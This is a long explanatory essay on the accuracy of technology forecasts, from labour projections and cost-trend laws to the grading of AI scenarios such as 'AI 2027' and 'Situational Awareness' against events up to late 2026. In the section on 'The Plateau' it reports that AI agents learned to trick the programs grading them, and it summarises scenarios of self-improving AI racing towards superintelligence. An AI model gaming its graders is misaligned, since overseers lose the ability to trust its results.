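The Bureau of Labor Statistics released projections for 2024 to 2034 in August 2025 and explained them in an article in January 2026. It expects total employment to grow by only 3.1%, mainly because the population is ageing and growing more slowly. It projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 3.9%, or about 760,000, and customer service jobs by 5.5%, while computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 10.1%. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains how the Bureau now includes the expected effects of AI in its projections for individual occupations. But the Bureau assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, and acknowledges that its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change".

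This assumption matters more for AI than it did for earlier machines. The 1966 commission measured delays for machines such as diesel locomotives and coal-mining equipment, which firms had to buy and install. An office can start using an AI model the same day, though reorganising the work around it takes longer.

Employment in some occupations has already diverged from the Bureau's projections for 2019 to 2029. The Bureau expected customer service jobs to fall by 2% by 2029, but they had fallen by about 7% by 2024. It expected 20% more interpreters and translators, but there were slightly fewer in 2024 than in 2019. There were already more paralegals in 2024 than it had projected for 2029, although AI can do much of their research and document review. The pandemic disrupted all three occupations, so AI isn't the only possible cause.

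Two studies from 2025 looked at the effect of AI more directly. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The results are compatible, because firms can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of the people they already employ.

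A review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded that no country yet collects all the data needed to measure how AI and automation affect work. The Bureau revises its projections every year as evidence arrives, so a sharp break in employment caused by AI would probably appear in the job counts before it appeared in the projections.

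## Numerical forecasts of technology before the AI boom

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will keep changing the economy at its historical pace. People who forecast individual technologies often make a similar assumption about costs, which researchers have tested against thousands of past prices. Some of the resulting forecasts were good, but other numerical forecasts by experts, companies and official agencies were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

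### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He afterwards lengthened the period to two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

y = B × e⁻ᵐᵗ

Here y is the cost after t years, B is the cost at the start, and m sets how fast it falls.

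Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

y = B × x⁻ʷ

In this formula, x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how quickly manufacturers learn. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, so applying his law to products that engineers keep redesigning extends it beyond the case he considered.

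Suppose a delivery drone costs $10,000 in 2027, when manufacturers have built 50,000 of them, and its cost has been falling by 20% every two years (m ≈ 0.11). Moore's law then gives a cost of about $4,100 in 2035. If cumulative production has also been doubling every two years and continues to do so, Wright's law gives the same cost, because production doubles four more times, to 800,000 drones, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. But if regulators restrict flights and cumulative production doubles only twice by 2035, Wright's law gives $6,400, while Moore's law still gives $4,100.

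Which law is right therefore matters to a government that wants cheap drones. If Wright's law holds, the government can bring the price down sooner by buying drones, whereas under Moore's law the price falls over time regardless of how many it buys.

### Tests on old prices

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasting to test both laws and four variants on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

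Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A variant that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The two laws performed similarly because production of almost every technology had grown exponentially, as in the first version of the drone example. The data therefore can't show whether a government could speed up progress by buying more of a technology. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law made a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction.

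Errors grew steadily with the forecasting horizon. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. With forecasts this accurate, a planner could predict that transistors would become vastly cheaper, but not whether a drone would cost $4,100 or $6,400.

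Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much confidence a forecaster should have in such a trend. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that a bad year raises the cost for all later years instead of being a temporary departure from the line. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is

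(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The error is in units of the technology's usual year-to-year fluctuation. The τ inside the bracket comes from new shocks piling up, and τ²/m comes from having misjudged the slope. With five past changes, the typical error twenty years ahead is about 14 times a normal year's fluctuation. With 33 it is about 6 times.

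They checked the model with 6,391 hindcasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for this, the model matched the size of the errors well. Beyond eleven years, there were signs that actual progress was slightly slower than the trend.

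Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. Continuing that trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95% range in the corrected model of about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, compared with the 27 cents that the trend implied. Prices had fallen faster than the central forecast but were well within the range.

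These tests make extrapolation look better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no clear improvement, including nuclear power. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells appeared within two years of each other in the 1950s. Solar panels have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while American nuclear electricity has become two to three times as expensive. A forecaster in 1960 had no long series for either and could not have known which one to leave out. Expert judgment would not have helped, since forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

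### Reviews of many kinds of forecast

Most technology forecasts concern events, such as the arrival of a device, so a grader has to decide how close to the forecast date the event must happen. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

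Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rate as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

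In later work for Open Philanthropy, the same consultancy applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) grades 435 forecasts on subjects including population, energy and the economy, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. It estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and is one of the few studies to score scenarios and numerical methods by the same rule.

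| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert judgment | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

The ranking agrees with the hindcasts, but the last column weakens it. Half of the successes for quantitative trend analysis came from a single NASA report on space, and without it the success rate drops to about 37%, not far above the rate for scenarios. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one RAND study. The documents also covered different subjects, and population is easier to extrapolate than the economy, where only 18% of forecasts succeeded.

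The statistical test doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat a random guess, because it could only have shown that a method did worse than guessing. The experts' 16% is below the 21% for a guess, but the difference could be due to chance.

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. Both reviews used the same rule, so their results probably differ because of the documents chosen. Open Philanthropy had picked its documents partly for their rigor.

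Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much higher score. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. Between four and ten senior Army scientists rated the accuracy of each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap between computing and everything else.

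Kott and Perconti's scoring rules explain much of the gap between their 0.76 and Fye and colleagues' 14%. They counted a technology as real if any developed country had tested a finished version, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020, even if it arrived early or few armies bought it. They also did not count technologies the forecasters failed to mention. They acknowledge that these omissions are as serious as false predictions, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't foresee.

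One of the five sources, *The War in 2020*, a thriller by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters, supplied 12 of the forecasts, including electromagnetic guns on aircraft. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon correctly predicted that no ground or air vehicle would have such guns by 2020. Kott and Perconti did not score the sources separately, partly because a novel's purpose is to entertain, so the study can't show whether the novelist did better than the analysts.

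### Delphi surveys

The expert forecasts came from an early and famous Delphi survey at RAND. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned panels of experts over several rounds about subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation, space and future weapons. Mullins found that 11 of the report's 61 gradable forecasts succeeded. Only about a third of the events had happened by 2018, on average about six years before the panels' dates.

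Grading was difficult even where the wording looked clear. The experts expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but American troops had carried the bazooka since 1942, so they must have meant something else. Other forecasts were clearly wrong. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's look back at the study, Bauman notes that the panel expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, but it did so in 2022. One expert predicted that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground, and Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the rest of the panel hadn't rejected the idea.

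Delphi surveys can do better on simpler questions. In 1981 a panel judged whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur within thirty years, and Kott and Perconti report that it got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The panel didn't have to name a year, so the result fits Fye and colleagues' view that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

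Predicting which of several similar technologies will succeed commercially is harder. HSE, a Moscow university, describes a 2026 study of the transport forecasts in Japan's Delphi surveys. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, thinks many of the experts' medium-term errors came from this difficulty, for example in choosing between battery and hydrogen cars.

The most impressive Delphi survey on computing was about how people would use computers. In about 1971 Paul Baran, who had helped invent the method the internet uses to carry data, asked experts about some thirty services that a home terminal might offer between 1970 and 1990. They included shopping, banking, electronic mail, ticket reservations and films from a video library. Nearly all of these services now exist, and people use most of them every day.

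The timing depended on the country. By 1990 more than five million French homes and offices had a Minitel, a small terminal on the telephone line through which people could bank, shop and book trains. Most American households got such services only after the web spread in the mid-1990s, and streamed films came a decade later. Baran's list identified what people would do more accurately than the European ambient intelligence stories of 2001, although the list had no characters or plot.

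### Telephones, internet traffic and solar power

In the usual version of an often-quoted forecasting failure, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in about 1980 how many Americans would have a mobile phone by 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. The actual number was about 109 million. The best source appears to be an October 1999 article in *The Economist*, which gives 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. If that is right, the error was far larger, since the world had more than 700 million mobile subscribers in 2000.

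McKinsey's study doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check the question it addressed or the price it assumed. According to the magazine, the consultants pointed to heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and expensive calls, all real problems with phones in the early 1980s. A cost trend would have helped, since Motorola's first handheld phone cost $3,995 and a fall of 20% a year would have brought that to about $110 by 2000. But a forecaster with the right price would still have had to guess how many people wanted to carry a telephone.

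The internet boom produced the opposite error, an overestimate. In the late 1990s executives at WorldCom's network subsidiary, and then a US Commerce Department report, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, both at AT&T's laboratories, compared the claim with data from network operators. They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but only roughly doubled each year from 1997. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16. Telephone companies laid far more fibre than they could use, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

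The people who repeated the 100-day figure were extrapolating from only a year or two of unusual growth. Farmer and Lafond's error formula requires at least four past changes.

Official energy scenarios underestimated solar power by ignoring how fast it was growing. A 2010 International Energy Agency scenario showed the world with about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency's later scenarios repeated the mistake, showing yearly installations staying roughly flat while actual installations kept rising.

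Extending the trend would also have been wrong, though by less. Solar capacity had been growing by about 40% a year in the decade before 2010, and fourteen more years at that rate would have given about 4,400 gigawatts. That is more than twice the real figure, while the agency's number was too low by a factor of eleven. The agency says that its scenarios describe what would happen under stated policies and are not forecasts, a defence similar to the one Shell's planners made of their stories. But governments and investors often read the agency's numbers as the expected future.

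### Uses that have no past data

Extrapolation has the best record with quantities that have changed steadily over a long series of measurements. Many forecasts of AI benchmark scores also use extrapolation, but most of these scores have much shorter histories. In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the National Academies, which advise the American government, warned against relying only on past data, much as Wack had.

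Forecasters can partly get around the difficulty of predicting new products by tracking components instead. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* forecast new technologies poorly, and proposes looking for rapid, long-running improvement in parts that many products share, such as chips and lasers. Someone who had followed the cost of chips, screens and batteries in 1995 could have seen from it that a pocket computer was coming, but not that people would use it to share a ride or film their dinner.

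The postal company faces the same limit. It can estimate when a drone will cost less than $4,000, but it has no past data on how many villagers will order insulin during a flood, because nobody has offered the service yet. A novelist can suggest that use, and scenario writers claim this ability as their advantage. Their record of predicting demand is weak, though, as the scores of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein showed.

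Extrapolating a trend sometimes gives better forecasts than a plausible story does. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay by Odlyzko, describes how both supporters and opponents of the railways expected trains to replace horses. But the railways increased the amount of goods to be moved, and horses had to haul them to and from the stations. The number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, so extrapolation would have given better forecasts for about seventy years. It failed once motor vehicles spread.

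## AI scenarios from 2021 to 2026 checked against events

A writer can also extend trends inside a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, did this in his August 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". He published it fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly anyone outside research had held a conversation with an AI. The post has become the best-known example of a scenario that came true.

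### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo started from the present and wrote the most plausible 2022 he could. He then treated that year as settled and wrote 2023 as its continuation, repeating the process up to 2026. He told Collier (2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) that he had extended the recent growth in model size and otherwise asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. A model that predicts text well can learn to write it, which gives a chatbot. The chatbot can write notes to itself to reach a better answer. Several models can then share a task and check one another's work, an arrangement he called a "bureaucracy" and most people now call an agent framework.

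Companies took these steps in roughly that order. Kokotajlo expected that by 2025 developers would focus more on letting models run longer before answering than on making them bigger, and that AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026. He also expected companies to earn back the cost of training within about a year, starting in 2023. He predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024, but they began in 2022. He thinks he was lucky to get so many of the exact years right.

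In 2025 an outside grader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. These counts are sums of the grader's yearly figures; the printed totals for partly right and wrong claims are each one lower. The share of claims graded right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader had the impression that the technical claims held up better than the social ones, as in the older lists of predictions. But the grading took about an hour and rested mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several marks after comments from Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues.

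Kokotajlo's biggest miss was propaganda. He described AI-driven persuasion and censorship growing from 2024 until American liberals and conservatives used separate versions of the internet. People did produce AI propaganda, but he now thinks he was probably wrong about how much there would be and how well it would work. He told Collier that he had expected technology companies to keep using moderation to favour the left, but several stopped. The technology he described would have been good enough for this part of the story, which also depended on the choices of companies and political parties.

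He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. In his scenario, developers create agents by training language models on games, and a model plays the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2025. Meta's Cicero played it at a human level in 2022. Agents did arrive when he expected, but they came from training on problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

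"What 2026 Looks Like" is famous because it did well, so it may be one lucky scenario among many. If a writer with no foresight had a 30% chance of getting each claim right, the chance of getting at least 19 of 35 right would be about one in 400. Luck would then be a good explanation if several hundred people had written equally detailed scenarios in 2021, but probably far fewer did. However, the claims depend on one another, which raises the chance of such a score above one in 400. A better test is whether the same person can write another accurate scenario that people follow from the start.

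### AI 2027 and the likeliest year

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, *AI 2027*, which appeared on 3 April 2025. In the story, coding agents improve through 2025 and 2026, and early in 2027 they begin doing most of the programming at the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain. AI research then speeds up so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, arrives around the end of the year. China steals OpenBrain's best model, and both countries cut corners on safety in the race that follows.

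Most of the authors expected these events to happen after 2027, although readers took the title as a prediction for that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by the co-author Scott Alexander, explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing the story would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

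The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median. A forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028 and 13% to 2029, and spread the other 45% thinly over later decades. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029 and there is a 75% chance the event comes after 2027.

Writing a scenario one step at a time also tends to make its timeline too short, as a reader of *AI 2027* pointed out. If each of ten steps usually takes two months but occasionally takes much longer, for an average of three, a writer who always chooses the usual case will finish the story in 20 months, but the real sequence should take about 30. This is probably one reason futurists so often expect things too early.

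AI 2027 was presented on launch day as a scenario set in the likeliest year, so that explanation wasn't invented later as an excuse. But a title reaches more people than a launch post, and it is fair to judge a forecast by a title chosen for its drama.

### How the pace multiplier works

The authors graded their story with a pace multiplier, on which 1 means that progress is on schedule. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model has to fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% when the authors wrote, and the story had it reaching 85% by mid-2025. The best model of that summer scored 74.5%, so the multiplier is

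(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, a gain of nine of the thirteen predicted points in roughly twice the predicted time, or about 0.35 times the predicted pace. The result depends a good deal on the date of grading, partly because scores jump when new models are released.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) was the first full grading of those predictions. The table combines some of its results with later ones from August.

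| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Gap between the best Chinese and American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its companies' AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
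| The top company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff, mid-2026 | Yes | Probably not |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace described in AI 2027, but this figure depends on the method of averaging. According to the footnotes of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each subject first, which gives 58% to 66%.

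Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the multiplier to redate the story. In the original, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and adjusting for that moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

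This assumes that the story gets the events and their order right and only the speed wrong. It would fail if some step took far longer than the others, as the chip factories did in the 2021 essay.

### Two upward revisions

By July 2026 the authors' preliminary figure was 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise was real, since companies' revenue and the use of coding agents had grown quickly. But the graders had also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the 0.19. They dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power as well, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Scoring the same predictions at each date would have shown how much of the improvement came from events.

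The August update called the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very much on point and its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. The largest numerical error was in how much the public cared about AI. Answers to the survey question chosen to measure this hadn't moved.

An outside reviewer graded AI 2027 more favourably than its own team did, although self-grading normally favours the author, as the verdicts of Hines and of Kurzweil's associate showed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything the story had scheduled for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Events had therefore taken six months to cover five months of the story, a pace of about 0.8, whereas the team calculated 0.65. The team also published its spreadsheet and chose the less flattering way of averaging. Its stake in the result could have biased it in either direction,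 because a slower pace made the story less accurate but also made the frightening part less imminent.

The newsletter Second Thoughts made the more serious complaint that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's help to software researchers stood at only 17% of the predicted level. That measure arguably mattered more than all the others combined, because everything after 2026 in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research.

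The number was a poor measurement, though. The AI Futures Project explains that it overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025 because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had not yet published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Such an error can make the multiplier too low. Suppose a scenario has AI's help rising from 10% to 30% in a year, while it really rises from 0% to 12%. The real increase is 2 of the predicted 20 points if measured from the scenario's starting point, a multiplier of 0.1, but 12 points if measured from the true starting point, a multiplier of 0.6.

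### The model behind the story

*AI 2027* supported its story with a numerical model of when AI would automate coding, and critics attacked the model more effectively than the story. The model used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some versions, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at fifteen minutes or fifteen seconds, so evidence about current AI hardly affects the forecast.

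The team had also published a graph with a curve that the model did not produce. In February 2026, actual time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve and 1.04 times the pace of the curve the team should have drawn.

The model estimated that an AI able to replace the best programmers would arrive in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found yet, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By then the team had built a better model, which estimated how much AI was speeding up coding and extended that trend.

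### The November update

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contradicted the new model within three months. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

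The publishable measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

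Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to count 80% of the extra 0.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). AI's contribution reaches that level about five months later in *AI 2027*, so the quantity that had been furthest behind the scenario in February was now ahead of it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a speed-up of 1.7 is larger than it sounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from more computing power and better software, and AI is speeding up only the software. If software normally supplies half of the progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter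 equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

In the August model, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If AI was speeding up progress that much, the forecast's Brier score is at least 1.84, where 2 is the worst possible. The story, written sixteen months before the model, came closer. The authors' expected dates had moved later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029. After METR's report, everyone who wrote the update expected AI to be able to replace Anthropic's or OpenAI's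 human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

How badly the model did depends on how accurate METR's figure is, and the public can do little to check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

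Even the published data allow different answers. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. But a forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

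The next table applies METR's 80% guess to each of these figures.

| Basis | Overall speed-up | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Jump plus steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

At the lower figures, the five-month lead over the story shrinks and may vanish, and the August model looks much less wrong. The 80% figure is a guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well it applies to messier work. However, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, so that report was not the only evidence of acceleration.

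Whatever the exact figure, *AI 2027* was roughly right about its central mechanism and its timing, which many readers in 2025 had found the hardest part to believe. Its account of governments has been less accurate, and the dates it gave for the steps after the speed-up haven't arrived yet.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page work is more argument than narrative, but it lays out a dated course of events. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would match human experts by 2027, companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, the United States and China would race, and the American government would end up running a national AI project.

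*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the main predictions in *Situational Awareness* as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on track are about the growth of AI's abilities, the scale-up of computing and the money companies spend on it. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fall far behind, but Chinese ones were only months behind the leaders. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which few graders of old predictions have done.

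Another evaluation, which its author had a language model draft in March 2026, identified revenue as the clearest miss, comparing a prediction of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 with a best figure of $60 billion. That verdict was premature and slightly misdescribed the claim. Aschenbrenner had asked when one big technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI. His estimate, which he called a naive extrapolation, started at $10 billion in early 2025 and doubled every six months, reaching about $80 billion in mid-2026 and $100 billion a couple of months later. OpenAI had reached only about $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the $60 billion probably adds several companies together.

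His claim was about a single company, so he was further off in March than the evaluation implied. His error is still one of timing. Starting from OpenAI's sales level at the end of 2025, a company would reach $100 billion in about fourteen months if its sales doubled every six months, and in a little over eight if they grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years.

His account of China has held up less well. A commenter on the March evaluation saw little sign of large state support for a push towards the most advanced AI, and noted that the Chinese government had discouraged imports of American chips. *AI 2027* predicts that China will begin such a push in mid-2026, so the two best-known AI scenarios share this error. Both were written by people who knew one another's world and had less direct knowledge of the Chinese government, so their agreement was not independent evidence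 about Chinese policy.

### The Plateau

Not every scenario of the period assumed fast AI progress. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which describes five scenarios that differ in the speed of progress and in how many organisations control the best systems. Each scenario has several possible endings. The slowest is "The Plateau", and the fastest is a takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

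In "The Plateau", companies run out of good training data, and agents learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose patience, and money for large data centres becomes scarce by early 2026. One European company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025. Progress levels off by late 2026. In one ending, a disappointing training run in 2027 causes a mild "AI winter" in which people keep using the tools they have.

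"The Plateau" got several details right. By mid-2026 coding agents were as routine in many software teams as the story said, and models did learn to trick their graders. These details would have been just as true in a fast scenario, and *AI 2027* contains similar ones, though a lenient reader might give "The Plateau" half marks for them. The claims that set "The Plateau" apart were the shortage of money, the European catch-up and the halt in progress, and all three failed. Even by METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, AI is improving slightly faster than before.

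*AI 2027* deserves somewhat less credit by the same test. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that its description of how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when they published it. Its 2025 section has many correct sentences that a sceptic could have written in April 2025. Its forecast that AI would substantially speed up AI research by early 2027 counts for much more, because most sceptics would have rejected it.

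Özcan and colleagues gave no probabilities. If each scenario were given equal probability, their set would score 0.8 whichever one came closest to events. They could still have made the set more useful by naming a measurement that would distinguish the scenarios. Spending on data centres was a good candidate. A government that had decided in July 2025 to track it could have set aside "The Plateau" by the spring of 2026, half a year before METR's report.

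## Numerical forecasts of AI over the same years

While Kokotajlo and others were writing AI scenarios, researchers, superforecasters and newsletter readers were making numerical forecasts of many of the same developments. These forecasts specify a score, a sum of money or a date, so a grader seldom has to guess what the forecaster meant. Most forecasts of AI capabilities were too low, and some of the longest-range ones missed by decades.

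### A model of computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would need, using comparisons with biology such as the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Then she projected when a developer could afford that much, based on how fast computation would get cheaper, how much developers would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

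Cotra came close on price and spending, so she more or less foresaw the giant data centres of the mid-2020s. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies the value of a given amount of computation by 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243, a gain that would have taken 21 years at Cotra's rate.

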